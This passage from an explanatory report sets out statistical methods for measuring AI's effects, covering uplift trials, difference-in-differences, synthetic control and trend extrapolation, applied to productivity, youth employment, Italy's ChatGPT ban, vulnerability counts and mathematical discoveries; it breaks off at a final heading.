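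Whether to treat expectations as an error depends on the decision. An employer who buys an AI tool also gets any enthusiasm that comes with it, while a regulator who wants to measure the model's own contribution would rather exclude that enthusiasm. Skill with AI raises a similar difficulty. One expert expected a complete beginner to show little uplift at first but possibly much more after six months of practice.

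### Which remedies help?

A simple way to learn about contamination is to offer an amnesty after the trial, when participants can admit to using AI without losing their pay. The experts suggested removing the data of those who confess, but it would usually be better to keep these participants in their original group and use the confessions to estimate the difference in AI use between groups. People who break the rules may be the ones who found the task hardest, in which case removing them from the control group would raise its average and make AI look less useful. Paskov and colleagues also point out that rewarding good results makes a trial more like real life but gives the control group a reason to cheat.

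Reducing selection requires different measures. METR has considered shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay, to make giving up AI less of a sacrifice for participants. A short trial can't measure gains that grow with practice, such as those He and colleagues found among developers who used AI more heavily over time. METR has also considered assigning each developer to work either with or without AI for the whole trial. Developers would then have less opportunity to pick tasks according to whether AI was allowed, but METR expects even more of them to refuse to join, and the trial would need more people.

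Another option is to give everyone the same task, so that participants can't withhold the tasks on which AI helps most. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that gave participants eight hours of active working time to make a program for training an AI model run faster. The pilot randomly assigned them to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. No one had to work without AI, which should make recruitment easier, but the result measures uplift over an earlier model rather than over unaided work.

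The forum post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes doing this routinely. Engineers would attempt about 50 one-hour tasks with each new model, and nobody would see the same task twice. This would cost around $10,000 per model, compared with $1.9 million for the Active Site trial. But if each round hired new engineers, better results with a newer model could partly reflect more skilled engineers or more practice with AI. Randomising people between the old and new models in the same round, as METR did, avoids this problem.

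Companies can create a control group by withholding a tool from a small random share of their staff, known as a holdout group. If a company with 5,000 employees withholds it from 5% of them, the confidence interval for its effect will be about 2.3 times as wide as with an even split, but 4,750 people can use the tool. The other 250 may still use AI through personal accounts, and managers have to tolerate complaints until the trial ends.

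Phased rollouts are easier to accept because everyone gets the tool eventually. One expert noted that companies often can't supply all their users at once anyway, so measuring the effect adds little cost. If the order is random, the people still waiting form a proper control group. Managers often choose the order instead, so researchers have to rely on difference-in-differences, as Chen and Stratton did.

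### Can people who rely on AI represent a world without it?

Suppose a programmer needed 10 hours for a job in 2022, before using AI. The same job takes 8 hours with AI today, but 12 hours without it, because the programmer is out of practice. A trial that takes the AI away will measure a saving of 4 hours out of 12, or 33%. Compared with a world in which the programmer had never started using AI, the saving is 2 hours out of 10, or 20%. Both figures are correct, but a trial run today can measure only the 33%.

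There is little evidence on how large this difference is. After the main task in the Argentine experiment, participants answered further questions without AI. Those who had just used the assistant did no worse than the control group, and the less educated among them did slightly better. Cruces and colleagues cite other experiments in which people who had used AI in place of their own effort later performed worse without it. We can learn very little from a session of about 20 minutes about how two years of daily use affects a person's skills.

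Researchers could let a control group practise without AI for several weeks before measuring anything. This might restore some of the lost skill, but METR had trouble finding developers who would give up AI for even half their tasks. The people most dependent on AI would probably be the least willing to volunteer.

Recruiting people who never got into the habit of using AI is more practical, and Anthropic did this by limiting its trial to social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents. But such people are becoming less typical. Among the quantitative social scientists it surveyed, regular use of coding agents rose from 20% to 40% between March and October 2026. Those who had adopted agents by March were also producing more research than those who had not, so the remaining non-users are a poor guide to how adopters would have performed without AI.

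When a company is deciding whether to keep paying for AI, the comparison should include the loss of skill, because its current staff are the ones who would have to work without the tool. A trial with those staff is therefore suitable if enough of them will take part. An economist who wants to know how much AI has added to output since 2022 needs to know how people would work if they had never had it. If nearly everyone in an occupation already uses AI, a new trial can't show this, so the economist has to use older records or data from places that adopted AI later.

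## Can a comparison group be built after the fact?

If nobody withheld AI from a control group, the comparison group has to be made up of people, firms or countries that AI reached later or affected less. They will differ from the exposed group in other ways. Difference-in-differences and synthetic control use data from before AI arrived to remove as much of these differences as possible.

### Subtracting one change from another

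Difference-in-differences compares two changes:

effect = (exposed group after − exposed group before) − (comparison group after − comparison group before).

Suppose customer-support agents who get an AI assistant go from resolving 4 problems an hour to 5.5, while agents without it go from 2 to 2.5. The first group improved by 1.5 and the second by 0.5, so the estimated effect is one problem an hour. Comparing each group with its own past removes the original gap between them. Subtracting the comparison group's change removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a software update that made customers' problems easier.

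Anything that would have changed the two groups by different amounts remains in the estimate. In the notation of potential outcomes,

estimate = effect of AI on the exposed group + (change in its Y(0) − change in the comparison group's Y(0)).

The parallel-trends assumption is that, without AI, outcomes in the two groups would have changed by the same amount. Nobody can check this directly, so researchers check whether the outcomes moved in parallel before AI arrived. If they did, the assumption is more believable, but something else could still have affected one group at the same time as AI.

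The estimate also depends on whether one assumes that, without AI, both groups would have improved by the same amount or by the same percentage. The agents without AI improved by 0.5 problems an hour, or 25%. If the other agents would also have improved by 25% without AI, they would have reached 5 problems an hour, so AI added only 0.5, rather than the 1 estimated by assuming an equal improvement of 0.5.

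With many people and many months, researchers usually estimate the effect with an equation such as

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + λₜ + βDᵢₜ + εᵢₜ.

Here αᵢ stands for everything permanent about person i, and λₜ for everything that affects all people in month t. Dᵢₜ is 1 if the person has AI that month and 0 otherwise, εᵢₜ is the remaining variation, and β is the estimated effect.

This equation can mislead when people get AI at different times and its effect grows. Suppose AI adds 10 units to a person's monthly output in the first month and 20 from the second month on. Group A gets it in January and group B in February, and without AI neither group's output would change. Between January and February, B's output rises by 10 units because it has just got AI, and A's rises by 10 because its members are getting better at using it. If A serves as the comparison for B, AI appears to have had no effect. Newer versions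 of the method avoid this by comparing new users only with people who do not yet have AI, as in the alternative calculations by He and colleagues.

### An AI assistant for customer-support agents

The method works well when a company introduces a tool in stages. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2024), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a large business-software company. The company gave them an assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-3, that followed each customer chat and suggested replies the agent could edit or ignore. Access to the assistant raised the number of problems agents resolved per hour by 15% on average.

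The comparison is unusually good because agents who were still waiting for the assistant did the same kind of work in the same months. A seasonal rush or a faulty product would have affected both groups. However, the order in which agents got the assistant in the main rollout was not random. If managers had started with agents who were about to improve anyway, the 15% estimate would be too high.

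Less skilled agents gained 30%, and agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The most skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. *Generative AI in Action* reports a similar pattern from an experiment at Alibaba, whose results don't depend on assuming parallel trends. Response times fell by about 12% among the weakest fifth of agents and rose by about 9% among the strongest fifth. Customers of the strongest agents also became 3.5 percentage points more likely to come back within ten minutes.

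Comparing hours when the assistant worked with hours when it was down would miss part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that during unexpected outages, agents still did better than before they first had the assistant, especially if they had followed its suggestions closely, apparently because they had learned from it.

The study cannot show what happened to jobs. A company whose novices become more productive might hire more of them, or it might need fewer people.

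### Have young workers lost jobs to AI?

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for an effect of AI on jobs in the records of ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. They followed a fixed set of US firms that together have 3.5 to 5 million employees. The paper first appeared in August 2025, and its August 2026 version extends the data to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, an estimate of how much of the work language models could help with or take over.

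Between ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. If employment in the exposed occupations had grown as fast as in the others, it would have risen from 100 to 110. Instead it fell to 89, which is 19% below 110 (89 / 110 = 0.81). The same calculation with data to July 2025 gave 15%.

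Older workers showed no comparable gap, and there was no sign of widespread job losses. Firms had mostly hired fewer young people for exposed jobs, rather than losing more of the young workers they already had.

This is a difference-in-differences comparison of occupations that uses exposure to AI as a proxy for its use. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the results as early indicators, not causal estimates. Older workers provide a useful check, because a fall in demand for, say, software should also have put 45-year-old programmers out of work. But this check cannot rule out causes that mainly affect young workers. When firms stop hiring, existing staff keep their jobs but new graduates cannot find any, whether or not AI is the reason.

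### Interest rates, over-hiring and other explanations

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested other explanations by adjusting for further differences between occupations. The table shows how far employment growth among 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell short of growth in the least exposed fifth. It covers firms with records since 2018. The 95% intervals are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

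| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15.2 points | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 points | −19 to +3 |

US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, so critics suspected that expensive borrowing had stopped firms from hiring. Adjusting for interest rates barely changes the gap. The occupations most sensitive to rates include construction jobs, which have little exposure to AI. In an earlier reply to critics, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), the same economists argued that rates affect employment in general but do not explain well why entry-level hiring fell so much more. The measure of sensitivity comes from data before 2020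 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may not capture how the 2022 increases affected office jobs. But the gap kept widening after rates had stabilised and begun to fall.

Technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, which could explain some of the fall in young people's employment in exposed occupations. Leaving out computer occupations hardly changes the estimate, and leaving out technology firms reduces it only slightly. The longer history is more informative. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed ones between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise and were complete by about November 2022. The other 17 came later and need another explanation.

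The two kinds of occupation were also not on parallel trends before ChatGPT, which is a serious problem for a difference-in-differences study. The return to the old level in 2022 makes it less likely that the end of the boom alone explains what followed, but it does not show that the two would have moved together afterward without ChatGPT.

Remote work might make firms less willing to train beginners. It accounts for little of the gap in these data, but Lambert and Schindler (2026) found that adjusting for it greatly weakened the link with AI exposure. They used online professional profiles and job advertisements. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to follow the same method with payroll data and still found a link. They attribute the disagreement mainly to the different data, though the two studies also define junior workers differently.

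Adjusting for education changes the estimate most. Controlling for the share of workers with a degree halves the gap, from 18 points to 9, and the interval then includes zero. If school closures left recent graduates less prepared, or demand for graduates fell for some other reason, the adjustment is right and the unadjusted figure attributes too much of the gap to AI. But language models may be especially good at work that relies on what people learn from books and courses. In that case, a high share of graduates is partly a sign of exposure to AI, and the adjustment removes some of the effect it is meant to isolate. We can't tell from these data which explanation is right, so both estimates are worth keeping in mind.

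Five other measures of exposure to AI gave similar results, with young people's employment falling by 10% to 13% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. This agreement is only partly reassuring, because most such measures rank computer-based office work highly and could all reflect the same problem in office jobs, unrelated to AI. A more discriminating test used records of what people ask Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to do. Young people's employment fell more in occupations where people mainly handed whole tasks to Claude, but not in those where they mainly worked with it. AI is a more natural explanation for this pattern than interest rates or remote work.

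### Are ADP's clients typical?

The size of the gap may also be specific to the firms in the sample. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The interval around the survey estimate ran from a 5.5-point gap to a 1.1-point lead for the exposed occupations.

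The two sources gave similar figures for professional, information and financial services (23.1 and 21.3 points). They differed most for education, health and public administration, where the survey showed young people's employment growing much faster in the exposed occupations. Changes in how the Census Bureau weighted the 2024 survey may explain some of this. Young people may also have found similar jobs at firms outside the payroll sample, such as start-ups. If so, part of the loss in the payroll data would reflect moves to those firms.

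According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, a US Census Bureau study of government payroll records (Tucker, 2026) found a consistent pattern by age and industry and only a limited role for interest rates. They also cite Frank and colleagues (2026), who found that jobs exposed to AI had begun to deteriorate before ChatGPT. Together, these studies make it likely that the decline in entry-level hiring is real and extends beyond ADP's clients, but AI's share of it remains uncertain.

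### Denmark: comparing users with non-users

The ADP results don't show whether the firms that stopped hiring young people were the ones using AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, could check this for Denmark. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, journalists and teachers. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024.

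Humlum and Vestergaard's results for pay show why data from before ChatGPT matter. Chatbot users whose employers encouraged them to use AI earned about 9% more than similar people who neither used it nor had such encouragement, and users without encouragement earned 4% more. Both gaps already existed before ChatGPT. When the researchers compared changes since November 2022, the effect on earnings was close to zero. After correcting for users' pay already growing slightly faster, they could rule out average effects larger than 2%. Without this correction, the limit was 3%.

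Even daily users and people who said AI saved them over an hour a day showed no gain in earnings. 97.7% of users said chatbots had not affected their pay.

In Denmark, as in the United States, the number of young workers had fallen in several exposed occupations. But the Danish decline was no larger at workplaces that encouraged AI use than at others. The estimates rule out a reduction of more than a third of a percentage point in young workers' share of jobs at the workplaces that encouraged it, which made up about 43% of the total. Adoption could therefore account for at most 0.43 × 0.33 ≈ 0.14 points of the roughly 0.6-point overall decline in that share.

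This calculation depends on what happened at the other workplaces. Suppose every employer expects AI to take over junior work soon and cuts junior hiring by 10%, whether or not its own staff use chatbots. Hiring then falls equally in both groups of workplaces, and the comparison shows no effect. Humlum and Vestergaard call this shared change, which the method can't detect, the "missing intercept". They argue that it is small, because firms that adopt AI should affect other firms only if their own employment or pay changes, and neither did. This is a good argument about competition between firms, but it does not cover employers who cut hiring because they expect AI to do the work later. Humlum and Vestergaard also mention such hiring freezes as a possible cause of the decline.

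Workers in the comparison workplaces also used AI. About 41% had used chatbots at work where employers offered no encouragement, chatbot or training, compared with 76% where employers encouraged chatbot use but provided neither a chatbot nor training. If AI affected employment only through such use, the study measured the effect of a difference of about 35 percentage points. The correction described earlier for control groups that use AI would then raise the 2% limit on changes in a workplace's total hours to nearly 6% for a move from no workers using chatbots to all of them using chatbots. Even that figure describes light use, because few of these workers used chatbots every day.

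The American and Danish findings can therefore both be right. Young people may be losing opportunities in exposed occupations even though workplaces that adopt AI do not cut more young people's jobs than other workplaces do. The Danish data also end 18 months before the latest American figures, and they cover chatbots but not the more independent agents that came later.

### Synthetic control

Difference-in-differences needs a comparison group that changed as the exposed group would have without the exposure. If only one country, firm or website was exposed, there may be no other single unit similar enough to compare it with. Synthetic control instead builds a comparison from several unexposed units, called donors.

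Let Y₁ₜ be the exposed unit's outcome at time t, and Yⱼₜ that of donor j. The method gives each donor a weight wⱼ, choosing the weights to minimise

Σ (Y₁ₜ − Σⱼ wⱼYⱼₜ)²

over the period before exposure. No weight may be negative, and the weights must sum to one. The synthetic control is then a weighted average of real units and cannot lie outside their range. After exposure, the estimated effect is the exposed unit's outcome minus that average.

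Suppose the exposed unit was at 100 before AI arrived, and two donors were at 80 and 120. Weighting each donor by one half reproduces the 100. Later the donors are at 88 and 128, so the synthetic control is 108. The exposed unit is at 90, so the estimated effect is 90 − 108 = −18.

If the exposed unit had started at 110, the first donor's later performance would have had a weight of one quarter and the second's a weight of three quarters. If it had started at 130, no permitted weights would have matched it, and the method should not be used in such a case.

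Matching a single past value is easy and proves little. A match over several years of ups and downs is more convincing because it suggests the donors respond to the same forces as the exposed unit. But with many donors and a short history, the weights may fit random fluctuations that will not recur.

To judge whether −18 is large, researchers run placebo tests. They treat each donor as if it were the exposed unit, build a synthetic control for it from the other donors, and record the gap. Since AI did not reach the donors, these gaps show the method's error when there is no effect. If the real gap is larger than all 19 placebo gaps, the exposed unit ranks first of 20, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time if every unit were equally likely to rank first. With only two donors, its best possible rank would be first of three, so even a very large effect would be weak evidence. Researchers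 should also give less weight to placebo gaps for donors that the method matched badly before exposure began.

The whole calculation fails if AI did affect the donors. Suppose it cut the second donor's outcome by 10. Without AI, that donor would have stood at 138, the synthetic control at 113, and the true effect would be 90 − 113 = −23. In general,

estimated effect = true effect − weighted average of AI's effects on the donors.

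Here the estimated effect is −23 − (½ × −10) = −18, which understates the damage to the exposed unit because the donor was damaged too. The estimate can also overstate the damage. If the second donor had instead gained 10 because customers moved to it from the exposed unit, it would have stood at 118 without that gain, and the true effect would be only −13.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and the ban lasted about four weeks. It let researchers observe people who lost access to ChatGPT on a date those people had not chosen. Two teams used public GitHub activity to compare programmers in Italy with those in nearby countries, and they reached very different conclusions.

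*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) used difference-in-differences to study Italy's ChatGPT ban, with data on more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, software releases fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered. About 2.4% of these users published a release on a typical day, and the ban lowered this share by 1.2 percentage points. The paper's standard error gives a 95% interval for the fall of about 9% to 91%. The other three measures of activity showed no significant change for these users, and none of the four did for users without an organisation. If eight such tests were independent and the ban had no effect, at least one would appear significant about a third of the time.

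In 2024, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced their earlier paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*. It used the same method on over 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and looked at four working days on either side of the ban. This time, less experienced users became about 10% more likely to show any productive activity in the first two working days of the ban. Experienced users' overall output did not change, though they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. One interpretation is that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing novices down. But the study mostly recorded whether users did a given kind of activity each day, not how much of it they did.

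Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, objected that a few days is too short for software projects, which go through repeated rounds of design, coding and testing. They followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the ban, the four weeks it lasted and four weeks after. Also using difference-in-differences, they found that losing ChatGPT reduced programmers' output by 6.4%. Novices accounted for most of the productivity gain from access, which is nearly the opposite of the 2024 result.

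The longer period makes the 6.4% fall more relevant to ordinary work, but it also leaves more time for something else to affect output in one country. The study covers tens of thousands of programmers, but only Italy had a ban, so we can't rule out that Italian output would have dipped that month anyway. The average also includes people who had never used ChatGPT. If a quarter of the Italian programmers used it, their output would have had to fall by about 26% to produce an average fall of 6.4%, which is a large effect for a chatbot that was only four months old.

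Italy also still had access to AI during the ban, because GitHub Copilot remained available and people could reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) tested whether people got around the ban by comparing Italy with other European Union countries. They used generalised synthetic control, a variant that estimates patterns shared by the donor countries and how strongly Italy follows each one, without requiring non-negative weights. On the first working day of the ban, Italian searches about VPNs were 52 points above the estimated counterfactual, on an index from 0 to 100. Over the week, the number of people using Tor bridges, which are hard-to-block entrances to an anonymous network, was about 10% higher than expected.

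These results make the estimates of output harder to interpret. If programmers worked around the ban, the studies understate ChatGPT's contribution. But if programmers lost two days looking for a workaround, the early fall in releases reflects that disruption and is weak evidence of how productive they would have been if ChatGPT had never existed.

### Question sites and freelance markets

Online platforms are a natural place to look for ChatGPT's effects because they keep detailed records from before its release. Programmers used to ask many of their questions on the website Stack Overflow. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues used difference-in-differences to compare Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful. They estimated that activity on Stack Overflow fell by about 25% within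 six months of ChatGPT's launch. If some Russian and Chinese programmers also used ChatGPT in place of their own sites, the true effect was larger.

Bonabi and colleagues cite Burtch and colleagues (2024), who found that ChatGPT reduced the number of questions on Stack Overflow but had no effect on Reddit, a general discussion site. This contrast makes a general decline in online discussion a less likely explanation for the drop. Neither study shows that programmers learned less, since a chatbot may have answered the questions they no longer posted.

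Teutloff and colleagues (2025) compared demand on a freelance platform before and after ChatGPT's launch, a design called an event study. Demand for skills that AI could replace, such as writing and translation, fell by 20% to 50% relative to their estimate of the trend without ChatGPT. Demand rose for skills that AI complemented or left alone. The skills AI left alone may be poor donors, because clients who save money on translation may spend it on other freelance work. A comparison with those skills would then exaggerate the fall, as in the example where customers moved to the second donor.

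### Fewer and fewer untouched donors

These studies worked because some people, countries or occupations still had little contact with generative AI in 2022 and 2023. But by late 2024, according to the Danish survey, about two-fifths of workers in exposed occupations had used chatbots even where their employers did nothing to promote them.

AI also affects people who never use it. Among Danish workers who had not used chatbots, 4% reported new work because of them. The figure was 10% among teachers, mostly because they had to monitor and respond to their students' use of AI. A researcher who treated these teachers as unexposed would include part of AI's effect in the baseline.

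Places and occupations that AI has still barely affected tend to make poor comparison groups. Roofers use little AI at work, but changes in their employment are a poor guide to what would have happened to accountants without AI. Russia and China had limited access to ChatGPT, but people there can use other chatbots, so their websites are less suitable for comparison than they were in 2023.

Researchers can still compare groups with more and less exposure to AI, provided they describe the result correctly. Suppose AI raises each user's output by 10%, and 90% of workers in one occupation use it compared with 60% in another. AI has then raised average output by 9% in the first occupation and 6% in the second. A difference-in-differences estimate will be only about 3%, which is the effect of the extra use in the first occupation, not the full effect of AI.

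Researchers can also take the comparison group from an earlier period, as Demirer and colleagues did. But going back one year no longer reaches a time without AI, and going back to 2021 means the comparison will include the effects of everything else that has changed since.

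## Can a past trend stand in for a world without AI?

When AI has reached every possible comparison group, researchers can still fall back on trend extrapolation, which projects a series' own past forward. They usually fit a line to the logarithm of the figures from before a chosen break date, because anything that grows by a constant percentage then follows a straight line:

log Yₜ = a + bt, fitted to the years before the break,

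effect in year t = Yₜ − exp(a + bt).

Suppose people report 100, 110 and 121 flaws in some software in three successive years, and 200 in the fourth, after AI arrives. Extending the earlier growth of 10% a year gives a prediction of 133 for the fourth year and an excess of 67. But suppose 70 flaws were reported the year before the series began. Someone who includes that year will find average growth of 20%, predict 145 and attribute 55 to AI. Fitting a least-squares line to the logarithms of the four pre-AI figures gives a prediction of 152 and an excess of 48.

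None of the three answers separates the effect of AI from the effects of other changes. If the software's owner also began paying for reports in the fourth year, any extra reports prompted by the payments would count as an effect of AI.

### METR's note on discoveries

*Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, an August 2026 note for METR by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, looks at past trends to see whether AI has sped up discovery. It uses public records of software vulnerabilities, solved mathematical problems and improved algorithms. Cunningham and Rush marked January 2026 as the point after which AI's effects might become visible and looked for changes in slope, but did not calculate a gap for each series. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and they warn that some mistakes probably remain.

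They found a sharp acceleration in vulnerabilities, some acceleration in mathematics and no clear acceleration in optimisation. The table shows four of the vulnerability series. cURL is a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet, and OpenSSL encrypts connections. The figures are counts of CVEs, entries in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures.

| Software | 2025 | 2026 so far | Annual pace relative to 2025 | Marked as AI-found |
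|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times | 15 (42%) |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times | 18 (46%) |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 37 (11%) |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 26 (1.3%) |

The rise has continued since then. *curl on OSS-Scanner*, a post by cURL's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, reports 81 confirmed vulnerabilities for the year by November. Cisco Talos, a security research group, counted 975 in Microsoft's September release and 1,415 in October's, compared with about 100 a month before June. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives two counts for all software by mid-November, 100,222 and 97,664. The total for all of 2025 was 48,150.

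### Which date, and whose counting rules?

January 2026 is a reasonable break date, but so is April, when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) dates the surge in newly found flaws from that release. Microsoft's monthly figures jumped only in June, so an average that starts in January mixes five ordinary months with the surge. A researcher who looks for the sharpest bend in the chart will always find one, so it is safer to choose the date from what is known about when people got the tool.

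At its 2025 pace, Microsoft would have issued about 760 CVEs by 11 August 2026. It issued 1,927, so the trend method attributes almost 1,170 to AI, but only 26 carry an AI credit. That count is almost certainly too low. Stenberg writes in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that nearly every security report cURL receives now involves AI, though reporters rarely mention which tool they used. Microsoft also told customers in July to expect more fixes because AI was helping defenders find more problems. For Microsoft, 1,170 is therefore a better guess than 26, though some of those CVEs could have other causes.

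*CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) found that the 20,293 CVEs published across the whole catalogue from January to April were 46% above a forecast made in February. Most of the excess came from GitHub and the security company VulnCheck, which together published about 4,300 more CVEs than in the same months of 2025. Some of GitHub's CVEs were for flaws it had already listed in its own database. Gamblin put the share found by AI at under 1%, so attributing the whole excess to AI would have greatly overstated its effect.

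Cataloguing explains less of the later increase. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reports that FIRST, the association of security teams that made the forecast, cited both AI-assisted discovery and changes in reporting in its June update. By November, Cornelißen reports, Josh Bressers of VulnCheck was attributing most of the increase to AI.

Counting rules can also lower the counts in a series. cURL's developers accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026 because, Stenberg explains, they needed a rest from them. They have since made their criteria for a low-severity vulnerability stricter. In November, Anthropic's scanner reported 45 vulnerabilities in cURL. The developers confirmed five and classed another 36 as ordinary bugs, some of which might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier. By contrast, according to *What do 2025 CVE numbers mean* (2026), the Linux kernel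 team assigns CVEs to bugs knowing that some are not vulnerabilities, because any bug might turn out to be one.

Spending has also changed. Cunningham and Rush note that Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for finding and fixing flaws with Mythos Preview, and that fear of AI may also have increased spending on traditional searches. If companies would have spent some of this money on human auditors anyway, the flaws those auditors would have found belong in the baseline. If they spent it only because AI made searching cheaper or attacks more likely, the extra discoveries are part of AI's effect, including those people made by hand.

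### Known and exploited vulnerabilities

A simple count gives a trivial flaw the same weight as a disastrous one. Counting only the flaws that attackers have used is one way to allow for this. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that published vulnerabilities rose by 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities rose by 37%. In a mid-year comparison, Cisco Talos' *Don't swing at everything* gave increases of 49% and 13%, respectively.

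According to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026*, the ratio of newly exploited vulnerabilities to new CVEs fell from 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026. Attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI, or 1.3%, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report*, so these flaws are not obviously less dangerous than others.

Exploitation often comes months or years after publication, so the smaller rise may partly reflect this delay. VulnCheck counted 495 newly exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026, and Cornelißen reports that VulnCheck's count for the year had reached 1,363 by mid-November. If the two figures use the same definition, the daily rate more than doubled after June. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports a narrower count by Google researchers, who found 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026 and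 127 in all of 2025.

Even a flat count of exploited vulnerabilities would not show that AI had no effect, because two large effects could cancel out. Attackers who use AI add to the count, while defenders who use AI keep it down by finding and fixing flaws before anyone exploits them.

### Mathematics has too few events or too many papers

Mathematicians agreed that famous problems mattered before anyone solved them, so there is no need to judge whether a solution is valuable. But solutions are rare. When Cunningham and Rush compiled their lists, mathematicians had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems since 2000. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, on 20 November 2026. The company's AI, Claude, had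 found the proof.

The past rate of solutions is almost no help in judging whether the Riemann hypothesis would have been proved without AI. One solution in the 26 years from 2000 to 2025 is consistent with a chance of anywhere from about 0.1% to 19% of a solution in any given year. The case for crediting AI depends on the record of how Claude found the proof, and on the fact that mathematicians had failed to find one since 1859. The hypothesis is also on two of the other lists in the note, David Hilbert's from 1900 and Stephen Smale's from 1998, so adding up the lists would count one proof three times.

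A longer list gives a somewhat better baseline. People solved 13 of the 100 open problems collected by the mathematician Ben Green between 2019 and 2025, just under two a year. Three more results followed between his December 2025 revision and mid-August 2026, two of them with AI (counting the solution of half a problem as one result). At the old rate, the chance of three or more results in that time would be a little over one in ten. This fits the note's cautious label, "possible acceleration".

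Paul Erdős left a long list of problems, and solutions to them seem to have accelerated in 2026, with many attributed to AI. Solutions had also accelerated in 2024, for reasons that Cunningham and Rush cannot explain. Cunningham and Rush took most dates from the papers cited for each solution, although the owner of the website that tracks the problems warns against using his records to measure the pace of progress.

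Papers are plentiful, but their value is harder to judge. Submissions in combinatorics to the main preprint server rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July, compared with a monthly average of 368 in 2025. This could mean twice as many results, the same results in smaller pieces, or many weak papers. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, looked for such changes across many fields up to June. Papers about AI had more than quadrupled in number, but the overall acceleration in other papers was slight and recent. The number of theorems per paper had not changed noticeably. An AI reviewer checked 4,800 proofs and found, if anything, more errors in those from 2025 than in earlier ones.

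Brand also shows how a choice of unit can create a bend. Researchers who had posted papers before 2020 were putting their names on noticeably more papers a year. When Brand divided the credit for each paper among its authors, the trend was nearly flat, because teams had grown.

### Optimisation shows no clear bend

Progress in optimisation is easier to measure, since anyone can time a program or check the size of a compressed file. Cunningham and Rush followed seven series and found no clear acceleration in any of them. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 points a year on the Elo rating scale since 2013, and none of those gains are attributed to AI. The commercial solver Gurobi, which handles planning and scheduling problems, became 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% faster in its last four annual releases. Since 2010, mathematicians have lowered the best proven exponent for the number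 of operations needed to multiply large matrices only from 2.3737 to 2.3713.

AI has set records in two of the series. In a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible, a system from the company Hiverge cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23%. In the nanoGPT contest to train a small language model quickly, five improvements are credited to AI. Progress in that contest stalled from January to August 2025 and became regular in September, so a break date of January 2026 would put the start of the recovery in the "before AI" period.

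AI companies may also be keeping discoveries private. Google DeepMind disclosed in 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had sped up one important step in training its Gemini models by 23%. But companies have good reason not to announce gains that give them an advantage over rivals, so public records can't show how common such gains are.

A steady trend could also hide an effect of AI. Improvements often get harder to find as a program approaches its limits, so progress might have slowed without AI. Suppose a record improved by 10% last year and would have improved by only 5% this year without AI. If AI keeps the improvement at 10%, it has doubled this year's progress, but a trend analysis will find no effect. This is only a possibility, and it is implausible for series such as Stockfish, where AI has contributed almost nothing visible.

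### Why an "AI-found" label does not settle the question

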